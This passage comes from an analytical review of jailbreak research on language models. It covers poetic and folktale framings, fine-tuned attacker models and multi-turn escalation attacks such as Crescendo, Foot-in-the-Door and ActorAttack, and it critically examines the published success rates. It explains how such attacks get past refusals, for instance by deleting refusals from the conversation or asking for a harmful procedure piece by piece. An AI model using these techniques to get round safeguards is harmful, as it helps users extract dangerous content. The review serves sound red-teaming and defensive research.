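Verse also changes more than style. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, a follow-up on the open model Qwen3-14B, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which changes mattered. They took 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts, removed poetic devices from the poems and added them to the prose. Changing one device altered about 16% of the outcomes on average. Removing rhyme turned five of the 30 successful poems into refusals, while adding rhyme to the prose turned seven of 30 refusals into harmful replies.

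In those seven cases, the researchers had replaced explicit harmful terms with synonyms to make the lines rhyme, and the rhyme itself was not the cause. They then moved the explicit terms from the prose into the poems, and only this kind of change in vocabulary altered the outcomes consistently. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that poems succeed because they accumulate unusual features and lose the words that safety training has taught the model to refuse, rather than because of any single device.

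Vocabulary is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because rewording a request without a frame succeeded less than 2% of the time in the ReNeLLM experiments on older models. Length may also matter. The poems in the follow-up were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts, and the tests of separate devices did not control for length.

### A folktale to analyse

In Icaro Lab's next attack, the model analyses a story instead of writing one. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) draws on Vladimir Propp, a folklorist who described Russian folktales as sequences of plot functions from a set of 31, such as a villain causing harm or the hero receiving a magical object. The prompt contains a short cyberpunk story in which a character learns a harmful procedure, followed by a request to analyse the plot in Propp's terms. In the bakery example,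 the model would explain what the old baker's lesson contributes to the tale, and a thorough explanation would include the recipe.

The researchers wrote 40 such tales and tested them on 26 models, the 25 from the poetry study plus a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The overall ASR was 71.3%, and individual models ranged from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Scout. The table compares each developer's results with those from the 1,200 paired prompts in the poetry study.

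| Developer | Prose | Verse | Folktale analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | 91.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 91.2% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 86.7% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 79.9% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 77.8% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 52.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 50.0% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 47.5% |

The last column uses different, handwritten requests, so the difference between the verse and folktale results partly reflects the quality and content of the prompts. The 20 handwritten poems are a fairer comparison. OpenAI's models averaged 26% on them and Anthropic's averaged 30%. Both developers' models were still considerably less resistant to the tales than to these poems, and GPT-5 nano went from 0% on the poems to 38% on the tales.

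The success rate also varied by kind of harm. It reached 95% for harmful manipulation and 89.7% for cyberattacks, compared with 51.5% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and 46.2% for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Bisconti and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models more intensively on weapons, and because manipulation fits more naturally into a story than a technical process does.

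The study's first hypothesis was that folktale analysis would beat both direct requests and ordinary fiction, but it reports no results for either with the same content, so it cannot show how much the analysis adds. The tales also contain seed material for the harmful procedure, which raises doubt about the judges' verdicts, as it did for RTS-Attack.

It is also unclear how many tales the figures cover. One table is labelled as covering all 40, while others with the same overall average are labelled as covering the ten most successful. If the second label is right, choosing the best prompts inflated the 71.3% figure. One complete run of ten or 40 tales cannot produce a rate of 94%, so some replies must be missing or some prompts must have been repeated.

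### A model trained to write the frames

Both of those studies used one kind of frame at a time. In *Jailbreak Mimicry*, Ntais (2025) instead trained a small attacker model to choose and write a frame for any request. He fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 529 pairs of a harmful request and a reframed version that had worked against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The frames included screenplay fragments, passages from novels, game design documents and research settings. The attacker then wrote one prompt for each of 200 AdvBench requests it had not seen in training.

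When the 200 requests were sent directly to GPT-OSS-20B, three succeeded (1.5%). The success rate rose to 12% when an untrained model reframed the requests and to 81% when the trained attacker did. The trained attacker's prompts also succeeded on 79.5% of requests with Llama 3, 66.5% with GPT-4 and 33% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many of the frames therefore transfer to other models, even though the attacker had learned only from frames that worked on GPT-OSS-20B.

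| Kind of harm (number of requests) | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (72) | 93.1% | 88.9% | 25.0% |
| Fraud and deception (33) | 87.9% | 78.8% | 42.4% |
| Physical harm (27) | 55.6% | 51.9% | 40.7% |
| Psychological manipulation (21) | 52.4% | 42.9% | 23.8% |
| Misinformation (18) | 88.9% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Financial crime (13) | 76.9% | 92.3% | 30.8% |
| Illegal substances (11) | 100% | 100% | 63.6% |
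| Hate speech (5) | 60.0% | 100% | 20.0% |

The fraud figure for Gemini is its total of 66 successes minus its successes in the other categories. The last few rows cover so few requests that one more success or failure would change their rates by many percentage points. The lower rate for physical harm on GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3 and the high rate for hacking are better supported. GPT-4's rate for hacking was only 50%, which Ntais attributes mainly to code too vague to be of practical use. A judge who counted every non-refusal as a success would have reported a much higher rate.

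The Llama 3 figure overstates how often a user would receive a harmful answer. The model sometimes wrote a harmful answer that a separate filter then replaced with a refusal, and Ntais counted those cases as successes because an attacker might capture the text before the filter acted. The paper is also inconsistent about who judged the replies. According to the abstract, Claude Sonnet 4 scored them automatically, with human checks. According to the methods section, humans scored them first and consulted Claude on the roughly 15% that were uncertain.

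The test may also have been easier than it looks. Many AdvBench requests closely resemble one another, so some of the 200 test requests probably had near-copies among the 320 training requests.

Ntais argues that a story shifts the model's goal from safety to completing the creative task, and that an educational setting makes a request seem legitimate. The results can't be used to separate these explanations, because Ntais doesn't report separate rates for screenwriters, game designers and educators. A cybersecurity teacher asking for class material isn't telling a story, so the 81% is a result for plausible contexts in general, including fiction.

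### Hypotheticals and "for analysis only"

A hypothetical frame has no characters or plot, only the claim that the request has no real consequences. The customer might ask how someone would make the bakery's pie if they ever wanted to, or ask for the recipe only to study it. Someone could bake the pie from either answer as easily as from a recipe in a story.

A model can often write a good story without including the recipe, but a hypothetical question asking for the recipe requires the model to give it. A bare hypothetical also keeps most of the wording of the plain request, which should make the harm easier for the model to recognize. None of the studies discussed here presents the same request both as a story and as a bare hypothetical, so they don't test this reasoning directly.

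There is more evidence about prompts that ask for analysis. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote AILuminate requests in five ways and tested the results on 31 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One version was the folktale analysis. The others asked the model to translate dense bureaucratic prose, reconstruct a fragmented text, settle a theological debate or psychoanalyse the writer of a rambling memoir. In each case, completing the task meant producing something close to an answer to the original request.

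Direct requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones 55.1%. The theological debate succeeded most often, at 64.7%. The memoir succeeded least often, at 36.8%, although it reads more like literature than the debate or the bureaucratic document. Neither of those two formats needs a plot, so this kind of attack does not require fiction.

These rates are probably too high. The three judge models had instructions to mark a reply as unsafe whenever they were uncertain, and they received the reply without the original request. They would be more uncertain about a long interpretation of an obscure text than about a flat refusal, so the rule would raise the rates for the rewritten prompts more than for the direct ones. But it seems unlikely to account for most of a gap of 51 percentage points.

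*VirtualCrime* (2026), a study of how models behave in simulated crimes, offers some indirect evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refuses more often when a scenario seems to have real consequences. The study questioned models about logs of the simulated actions, and in some conditions added a claim that a user was carrying out the plans in the real world. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 4.5% of the time without added claims and 73.2% of the time when the prompt combined a strong version of this claim with one about responsibility.

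DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, rated the strong claim of reality as credible in 94.5% of runs and still never refused. Telling such a model that a request is only hypothetical would make little difference, since it did not refuse even when it believed the situation was real. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also never refused, but they almost never believed the claim, so their results don't show whether belief would have made them refuse. The test used questions about past actions in a simulation, not requests for instructions, which limits how far the results apply to jailbreaks.

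*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) gives a more formal way to compare these frames. It treats a prompt X as built from a goal G and a framing F, so that X = S(G, F). Stories, hypotheticals and requests for analysis are then different values of F for the same goal. Changing F doesn't change the payoffs of carrying out the task, but it changes how much weight the model gives them, and a large enough shift makes the model comply. The paper compares this to how people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", which describe the same facts.

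That separation works well for a hypothetical, where the goal barely changes. It is less exact for fiction, because someone who asks for a scene may really want one, and the same words could serve either goal.

### What blocking known templates leaves open

Developers can train a model to refuse a known template or filter out prompts that resemble it, but this may do little against other framings. In the fan fiction study, the model that best resisted the six old templates complied with about nine in ten of the register prompts. Two general defences that Luo and colleagues tried also reduced the success of the old templates proportionally more than that of the registers on most models. The folktale results suggest a similar limit for GPT-5 nano, which had refused every handwritten poem. In Jailbreak Mimicry, a trained attacker writes a new frame for each request, so developers have no fixed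 wording to block.

Bisconti and colleagues conclude in the folktale paper that there are probably too many such frames for pattern-matching defences ever to cover. That seems right about pattern matching, but the attacks do not succeed equally on every model. In the humanities benchmark, the rewritten prompts succeeded 81% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, 30.2% on GPT-5.4 and 9.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Galisai and colleagues did not optimize the prompts for any particular model, so the differences must come largely from the models and the safeguards around them. Some developers have evidently found ways to make refusal hold up much better in unfamiliar kinds of writing, although the benchmark covers only the models' replies and so cannot show how.

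## Gradual escalation across a conversation

In gradual escalation, an attacker moves a conversation from harmless questions towards a forbidden one over several turns. The attacker can read each reply before deciding what to ask next, whereas a single-prompt attack has to contain the whole request and ends with the target model's reply.

### The attack loop

These attacks all repeat the same cycle. The attacker sends a message, the target model replies, the attacker builds on that reply, and a judge checks whether the conversation has produced the forbidden content yet. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, reviewed 45 such methods and wrote the cycle in formal notation. For a single conversation it reduces to

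$$q_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid T, H_{t-1}, \sigma_t),\qquad r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1}),\qquad H_t = H_{t-1}\cup\{(q_t, r_t)\}$$

T is the attacker's goal, such as the bakery's secret pie recipe. H with the subscript t−1 is the history, which contains every message and reply before turn t. The attacker has a current plan, σ, and a way of turning the goal, the history and the plan into the next message, π. That message is q, the target model is V, and its reply is r. The attack succeeds if

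$$J(O_t, T)\ge\tau\quad\text{for some } t\le N$$

where O is the output under judgement, J is the judge's score, τ is the score needed for success and N is the limit on the number of turns. In the simplest case O is the latest reply, but it can also combine several replies.

The attacker's and judge's formulas include the goal T, but the target's does not. The target model therefore has to infer the goal from the conversation, whereas in a plain request the user states it. The attack succeeds if the score is high enough at any single turn, so a higher turn limit gives the attacker more chances.

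*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing these attacks, divides each one into five parts: a strategy, a method of writing messages, a method of revising them, a test of success, and a rule for when to continue, retry or start again. The last part matters because an attacker who starts again after each failure gets more than one attempt.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues sort the methods into four classes according to how the attacker organizes the harmful goal:

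- In a dialogue-escalation attack, earlier messages build a context that makes a later forbidden request seem reasonable.
- In a strategy-refinement attack, the attacker keeps the same goal and plans or revises the route towards it.
- In a trajectory-branching attack, the attacker explores several related conversations and uses what happens in one to guide the others.
- In a session-splitting attack, the attacker divides the goal among separate conversations and combines the answers afterwards.

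One method can belong to several classes. Crescendo and ActorAttack, both described below, count as dialogue escalation and strategy refinement, while Foot-in-the-Door counts only as dialogue escalation. A collection of conversations written by human attackers falls into the first three classes, since people escalate, change their plans and try different approaches. A safeguard that reads one whole conversation could in principle recognize escalation, but not a goal split among several conversations.

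### Crescendo

Crescendo is the best-known escalation attack. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft describe an attacker who opens with a general, harmless question related to the goal. In each later message, the attacker refers to something the model has just written and asks it to go a little further. The attacker needs to write very little harmful text because the target model produces it.

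When the model refuses, the attacker edits the message or tries a different one in a new chat. This removes the refusal from the history, so the model continues from a conversation in which it appears to have cooperated throughout, even if it has refused several times.

The researchers first tried the attack by hand on versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, with at most four attempts per task. It succeeded on all ten tasks with every model except Gemini Ultra, where it failed on one. The tasks varied widely in seriousness. Many people would see no reason for a model to refuse two of them, a rant about inflation full of swearing and a story in which one man cuts another with a knife.

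An automated version used GPT-4 as the attacker model on 50 AdvBench requests, with ten separate runs per request and up to ten rounds per run. On average, 56.2% of runs succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. When a request counted as successful if any of its ten runs succeeded, the rates were 98% and 100%. The per-run averages are closer to what an attacker could expect from one conversation.

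The paper's figures of 29–61% higher performance on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro match the gap between Crescendo's average success rate and each rival's, divided by Crescendo's rate. In percentage points, Crescendo led by 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro. Its closest rival on GPT-4, at 40.0%, was PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps revising a single prompt.

GPT-4 also judged the replies. It sometimes found that a reply completed the task but did not mark it as a success because the content broke safety rules, so the researchers had GPT-4 review its own judgments. They checked the highest-scoring replies by hand.

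These results are now mainly of historical interest. Another team, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), ran the attack on HarmBench requests in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*. Its success rate varied even among models from 2024, from 62% on GPT-4o to 38% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14% on o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

A small experiment in the Crescendo paper helps to explain why the model's own replies are useful to the attacker. The researchers tried to get Llama-2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word, and measured the probability that its answer would begin with "Sure", which usually meant compliance. After two preparatory turns, the probability was 99.9% for a final request that referred to the word only indirectly. It was 17.3% without the first of those turns, and below 1% when both turns were kept but the final request named the word in the polite form "the f-word".

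In this example, the preparation had almost no effect once the request named the forbidden item. It helped by letting the attacker ask without naming the item. The work on poems pointed in a similar direction, since the change that reliably altered the outcome was moving explicit terms back into the poems. The swear word experiment covers one short conversation and one model from 2023, and it measures only how the answer begins. Later studies have examined the internal workings of models during Crescendo conversations.

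### Foot-in-the-Door

*Crescendo* compares its attack to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In a 1966 experiment by Freedman and Fraser, people who had first displayed a small sign about safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, intrusive one. *Foot In The Door* (2024) had already used this effect, which it attributed to the human tendency to stay consistent, to build an automatic attack on language models.

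Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) developed a more elaborate version in *Foot-In-The-Door*. A helper model writes a series of requests that runs from harmless to forbidden, and the attacker sends them in order. If the target refuses a request, the attacker removes that request from the conversation. If the target's previous answer fully met the previous request, the attacker then inserts a request of intermediate severity. If that answer was more cautious than the request called for, the attacker instead asks the target to revise it to match the request.

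The attack succeeded on 94% of 100 JailbreakBench requests and 91% of 80 HarmBench requests, averaged over seven models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o was the most resistant, at 88% and 84%. The researchers made three attempts at each request and sent an average of 16 messages. If one success in three was enough and the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 61% per attempt would produce the 94%.

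The same tests show that using several turns is not an advantage in itself. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and hides it in a single prompt, succeeded on 75% of the JailbreakBench requests and 61% of the HarmBench ones. ActorAttack, a multi-turn method, succeeded on 59% and 55%.

The analogy with psychology has limits. A person who agreed to the small sign remembers doing so and may come to see themselves as someone who supports the cause. A language model that starts each reply from the text of the conversation can be influenced by its earlier agreement only through that text. The attack also deletes the model's refusals from the conversation, while an experimenter can't erase a person's memory of refusing. The results would look the same if the model were just continuing the pattern of a cooperative conversation, with nothing resembling a commitment. To support the psychological account,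 researchers would need to compare conversations in which the model had agreed to something mildly harmful with equally long and relevant ones in which it had not.

### ActorAttack

ActorAttack approaches the forbidden subject through the people and things connected with it. Ren and colleagues, who now call the method ActorBreaker, took the idea from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who described the world as a network of human and non-human "actors". In the bakery example, the actors might include the baker who invented the pie, a cookbook that printed a version of it and the inspector who checked the kitchen. The attacker asks about one of them, then about their work, and gradually reaches the pie through questions that a curious customer might ask.

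An attacker model plans the conversation by writing a question, predicting the target's answer, and writing the next question from that prediction. It can therefore write the whole series before the target sees any of it. Ren and colleagues suggest that this works because models trained on similar data give similar answers. They added an optional step that revises the questions based on the target's real replies, but they report that the attack already did well without it. Adapting to each reply may therefore matter less than one would expect.

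The attack's average success rate on HarmBench requests across six models was 77.7%. It succeeded 84.5% of the time on GPT-4o, 78.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 60% on o1-preview. None of the attacks it was compared with exceeded 14% on o1-preview. The paper's text reports an average of 45.0% for Crescendo, but the six Crescendo rates in the paper's table average 49.3%.

Repetition may account for much of the success. The attacker tried three actors per request, each in a separate conversation. According to *MT-JailBench*, the method starts again with a different actor if the last turn fails. Ren and colleagues tested six types of actor separately, and success rates on GPT-4o ranged from 32% to 52%, averaging 44%. If each of those figures represents one conversation per request, at least one of three independent conversations would succeed 82% of the time, close to the reported 84.5%.

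Another team, Weng and colleagues, measured a lower success rate for ActorAttack, 53% on GPT-4o with their own set of HarmBench requests. Both teams found their own method the most successful, as Microsoft had with Crescendo. Researchers know their own attack best and often run rivals with default settings, so these rankings are weaker evidence than the substantial success of several different methods.

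### Human attackers

The most direct evidence about what people can do in conversation comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red teamers, people who test models by attacking them, and had them use an ordinary chat interface to attack four versions of Llama-3-8B. Each version was protected by a defence with very low reported success rates for automated attacks. Up to three people worked independently on each of 240 HarmBench requests, with at most 30 minutes per person. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the successes.

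The human attackers exceeded 70% success on HarmBench. On the three defended models that the researchers could test fully, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined, even though a request counted as broken if any of the six succeeded. On the fourth, CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests, while its developers had reported 0% for the automated attacks they tried. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

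The automated results also did not predict which defence people would find harder to break. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than a related defence, RR, but the red teamers broke CYGNET more often.

The successful conversations became a public dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), which has 537 conversations with about five attacker messages each (2,912 in total). Some come from another experiment, in which people tried to recover biosecurity knowledge from a model trained to forget it. They succeeded less often than on the HarmBench requests, even with more time. Li, Han and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs some expertise to draw out highly technical knowledge. If so, a gradual conversation may be of limited use to someone who doesn't know which questions to ask.

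MHJ does not isolate the effect of escalation. The automated attacks used a single turn, while the human red teamers had many turns, their own judgement and a free choice of tactics, including disguised text and direct requests. In the HarmBench experiment, 91.6% of the successes took more than one turn, but nobody asked the red teamers to try the same requests in one message. The researchers advise caution in comparing the human and automated rates. The study does show that the defences' near-zero attack success rates on single prompts did not hold when a skilled person had half an hour to attack.

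### Stories told over several turns

An attacker can combine fiction with gradual escalation by developing a story over several turns. They might ask for the start of a story about an old baker, then for more about his morning, and then for more about what he does at the table. Attacks that researchers describe as narrative and multi-turn use the extra turns in quite different ways.

*Deceptive Delight*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, starts with a request for a story that links a forbidden topic with harmless ones. The attacker then asks the model to say more about each part. The harmful detail usually appears in the model's replies to this second request, where the forbidden topic is one of several events in the plot. The attacker can then use another turn to ask for more on that topic.

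The team tested eight unnamed models in 8,000 cases: 40 topics per model, with five versions of the attack for each topic and five repetitions of each version. The attack succeeded within three turns in 64.6% of cases on average, compared with 5.8% for direct requests about the same topics. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and for the quality of the harmful material, and a reply counted as a success if it scored at least 3 on both scales.

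The gap is large, and counting only replies that are both harmful and of good quality guards against including empty ones. However, this is a company's own test, and others can't check the results model by model. The team also switched off the content filters that normally surround a model, so the 64.6% reflects the models' own safety training rather than the products people used.

Unit 42 suggests that the model's limited "attention span" leads it to focus on the harmless topics and miss the unsafe one, but offers no test of this. A model that had missed the unsafe topic would be unlikely to write detailed material about it, and in the optional turn the attacker asks about that topic specifically. It seems at least as plausible that the model detects the topic but treats it as an accepted part of the plot. The gains stopped after the third turn. With a fourth, some models' responses became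 slightly less harmful, which Unit 42 attributes to the growing amount of unsafe text in the conversation triggering the models' safeguards.

*Chain-of-Lure* (Chang, Song and colleagues, 2025) sounds similar, but its chain is a series of questions within a single prompt. An attacker model writes a story with a setting and characters, and makes the questions part of the plot. If the target refuses, a helper model rewrites the story and the attacker tries again. These extra turns refine the strategy, and the story does not need to develop from one turn to the next.

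The single-message version succeeded on 83% to 100% of AdvBench requests, depending on the target model, and the multi-turn version succeeded on 100% for all five targets. These were older models, namely Vicuna, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and GPT-3.5. The perfect score is largely due to how the researchers measured success. They counted any reply without typical words of refusal as a success, and the attack keeps rewriting the story until it gets such a reply.

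Chang and colleagues call the keyword measure significantly flawed, and they added a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. The average score on AdvBench rose only from 4.05 for a single message to 4.22 with rewriting. With an average of 4.22, at most about 80% of the replies can have scored a 5. Many of the answers were probably harmful, but this better measure does not support a claim of complete success.

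The fan fiction study has the clearest example of a scene continued over several turns. Luo and colleagues opened with a screenplay prompt, then sent three fixed messages asking the model to expand the scene, make it more specific and combine its earlier replies. They did not use an attacker model to read the replies. Across eight models, the full sequence had an average attack success rate of 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the opening message alone.

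Almost all of the success therefore came from the first message. The rise of three percentage points is also hard to interpret, because the judges read the four replies as one text. A harmful first reply still counted, so later replies could more easily raise the combined score than lower it. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro again received only about 30 requests each, the gain is one extra success on Gemini and two on DeepSeek.

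Luo and colleagues also tested versions with some of the follow-up messages missing or repeated. Llama-3.2-3B scored 81.0% with the opening message alone and 82.1% with the full sequence, but between 66.9% and 69.0% in all ten other versions, even those that contained the full sequence plus one repeated message. Gemma-4-E2B showed the opposite pattern, scoring lowest in those two main conditions. The main conditions may have come from a separate run. If so, comparing them with each other could still be fair, but differences of a few points between them and the other versions would mean little.

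In the same experiment, ActorAttack reached 79.9%, Foot-in-the-Door 78.6% and Crescendo 38.3%, all below the screenplay script. The researchers ran these three as fixed four-turn templates, and the screenplay script was also fixed. Crescendo depends on building on each reply and retreating after a refusal, so a fixed template is a poor test of the method.

### Why the next request looks like a continuation

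Once a scene is under way, the attacker can ask for less in each message. If a customer opens by asking for a scene in which a baker makes the secret pie step by step, the whole request is visible in one message. Once the baker has reached the table, the customer can just ask what he does next. That message mentions neither a pie nor a recipe, so a safeguard that read it alone would have no reason to refuse it. The swear word experiment suggests how much gradual escalation can affect the model's responses as well.

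The earlier turns also give the model an ordinary reason to continue. Writers who work with a model often ask it to slow a scene down or describe someone's hands, and a model that stopped partway through a harmless story would be frustrating to use. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues argue that later requests "inherit the apparent legitimacy of earlier turns". The DeepInception results fit this idea, since follow-up questions worked better when they stayed on the story's subject.

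In the formal loop, the target model's reply depends on the whole conversation, but the model can still fail if it judges each step by how far it goes beyond the last one. Suppose the recipe has ten parts and the model refuses any request for more than three. A customer who asks for one part at a time stays under the limit and has the full recipe after ten turns. To prevent this, the model would have to consider what the user will have after its next reply. The judges in the fan fiction study did something close to this when they read the four replies together.

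Continuing a scene can help an attacker either by getting past a refusal or by adding detail to something the model has already agreed to write. These effects are easy to confuse because both raise a judge's score. In Unit 42's test, quality scores rose by 33% between the second and third turns and harmfulness scores by 21%, so a good part of the gain came from fuller answers. The screenplay prompts had already overcome most refusals in the first turn, so later turns mainly added material. Crescendo opens without a frame, so its early turns have to build up the context that a story would supply at once. Isolating the effect of that context requires tests that hold length and the number of attempts fixed.

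## Whether the extra turns themselves cause the success

An attacker who escalates over ten turns also builds up a long conversation and gets ten replies. High success could therefore come from the order of the requests, the length of the conversation, or the number of tries. The cause matters for defence because a limit on retries would stop much of an attack that works by repetition, but would do little against one that leads the model gradually towards the request.

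### What repetition alone could achieve

Suppose a model gives away the bakery's pie recipe in 10% of independent attempts. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

A customer who opened ten new chats and pasted in the same message would get the recipe 65% of the time without any escalation.

Having more attempts could by itself explain some published gaps between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its attack succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% within five, and attributes the increase to the attacker's ability to adapt to the replies. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time.

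These calculations assume that every request has the same chance of success, so they give the highest success rate that independent repetition could reach from a given average. If a model always gave away one recipe in ten and never gave away the other nine, the success rate for one attempt would also be 10%, but repetition would not raise it. Real sets of requests fall somewhere between these extremes.

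*Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues that multi-turn attacks owe most of their advantage to repetition, and that they do about as well as repeatedly sampling single-turn attacks. Testing that claim requires giving single prompts as many fresh tries as the conversation has turns. Most controlled experiments on multi-turn attacks don't make that comparison.

### Repeated requests and escalating ones

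Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, whose review supplied the formal attack loop, ran experiments to separate the effect of organized escalation from that of accumulated context. In the first, they sent 100 JailbreakBench requests to four models in three ways: asking directly, repeating the request with slight rewording after each refusal, and using Foot-in-the-Door, which escalates from harmless requests. The two multi-turn methods had a limit of ten turns. The last column below gives a calculated upper limit on what ten independent attempts could achieve at the direct request's success rate.

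| Target model | Direct | Repeated | Escalating | Ten independent attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Repetition added only two to six percentage points, while escalation added 39 to 62. This is good evidence that these models rarely comply just because a user keeps asking in the same conversation.

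It is much weaker evidence against resampling. The repeated requests appear to have been made in a single conversation, so the model could read its earlier refusals, and a model that has just refused is likely to refuse again. Ten new chats would avoid this problem. The last column shows that fresh attempts could in principle have matched the escalating attack on three of the models and come close on the fourth. Whether they would have depends on how evenly the 12% or 34% was spread over the requests, which the experiment does not measure.

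Foot-in-the-Door also deletes refused messages from the conversation, so the escalating attack differed from the repeated one in both its conversation history and the order of its requests. Either difference could have contributed to the gap.

### Changing the order of the questions

The second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of question order. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues used an attack called MRCJ (multi-round conversational jailbreaking), which asks a series of preparatory questions before the forbidden one. Each preparatory question has a label for how malicious it is. Keeping the number of turns fixed, the researchers arranged the questions from least to most malicious, arranged them randomly, or reused mild questions throughout. They then asked 50 forbidden questions from AdvBench.

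| Target model | Rising order | Mild questions repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

According to the paper, rising order did best on all seven models. It never did worse than the alternatives, but it tied with mild questions on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. Several other gaps are small. Out of 50 questions, rising order beat mild questions by two successes on Qwen2 and four on ChatGLM, although the paper lists ChatGLM among the models with the most pronounced advantage.

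Llama-3 provides the clearest evidence for escalation, since rising order beat both alternatives by at least 34 points. On Gemma, random order came within three successes of rising order, which suggests that including more pointed questions mattered more than their order. On the Vicuna models, a friendly, harmless conversation was enough. Random order did badly on those models, perhaps because an early alarming question led to a refusal that affected later replies.

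The results also show that a harmless conversation can raise the success rate substantially. The paper reports both a gain and a final success rate for each schedule. If the gain is measured from a starting rate, subtracting it from the final rate gives a starting rate of 0% for both Llama-3 and Qwen2. Mild questions would then have raised the success rate from 0% to 46% on Llama-3, more than half of the rise that escalation achieved, and from 0% to 96% on Qwen2.

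Length might explain part of that effect, but it can't explain the Vicuna results, where conversations with the same number of turns succeeded 24% or 96% of the time depending on their questions.

A further test in the same paper compared several ways of spacing the steps. An evenly rising schedule finished at 68% on Llama-3 and 96% on ChatGLM, compared with 82% and 74% in the table above. The set-ups may have differed in detail, but gaps of 10 or even 20 points between schedules may not be stable. The best spacing also varied from model to model.

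### Conversations compressed into one prompt

If a conversation works because the model is drawn in by its own replies, removing those replies should weaken the attack. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tested this with the 537 successful conversations by human red teamers in the MHJ dataset. The paper was later published under the title *M2S*, for "multi-turn to single-turn". The researchers kept the attacker's messages in order, dropped the model's replies and put everything into one prompt, formatted as a list in one of three ways. In the notation of the attack loop, the target's last reply changes from

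$$r_n \sim V(\cdot \mid q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2, \dots, q_n)$$

to

$$r \sim V(\cdot \mid q_1, q_2, \dots, q_n)$$

The table gives the attack success rate for the original conversations, the average rate across the three single-prompt formats, and the share of conversations for which at least one of those formats succeeds.

| Target model | Conversation | One prompt (average) | Best of three prompts |
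|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 78.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 86.4% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 61.6% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 87.7% | 95.9% |

The paper's main claim, that single prompts beat conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points, relies on the last column, where the single prompt gets three tries and the conversation gets one. With one try each, the single prompts did somewhat better on two models and somewhat worse on two. On Llama-3-70B, all three single-prompt formats did worse than the conversation.

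The same correction applies to the claim that single prompts slip past safety filters more easily than conversations. Llama Guard 3 let through 66.1% of the conversations but only 57% to 59% of the single prompts in any one format. Single prompts had a higher rate, 71.0%, only when the best of the three formats was counted.

Even so, the roughly equal success rates are evidence against length as the main cause. The compressed prompts averaged 1,096 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), about 60% fewer than the 2,732 in the conversations including the model's replies. The attacks also generally did not need the model's earlier replies.

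The replies may still have improved the answers. Ha and colleagues counted any StrongREJECT score of 0.25 or higher as a success. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the conversations earned a perfect score, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% of the single prompts. On Llama-3-70B, 16.0% of the conversations did, compared with about 11% of the single prompts. There was no clear difference on the other two models.

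These results do not show that an attacker could skip the conversation. Red teamers had already found the messages by trying things on a model and reading its replies before the messages were compressed, and the dataset contains only their successes. The original conversations were also at a disadvantage because their messages had been written for other models and could not adapt to the new ones. Some tactics, such as telling a model to carry on from its own refusal, depended on the exchange. Compression also keeps the messages in order, so an escalating series still escalates within the list.

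### Success in the opening turn

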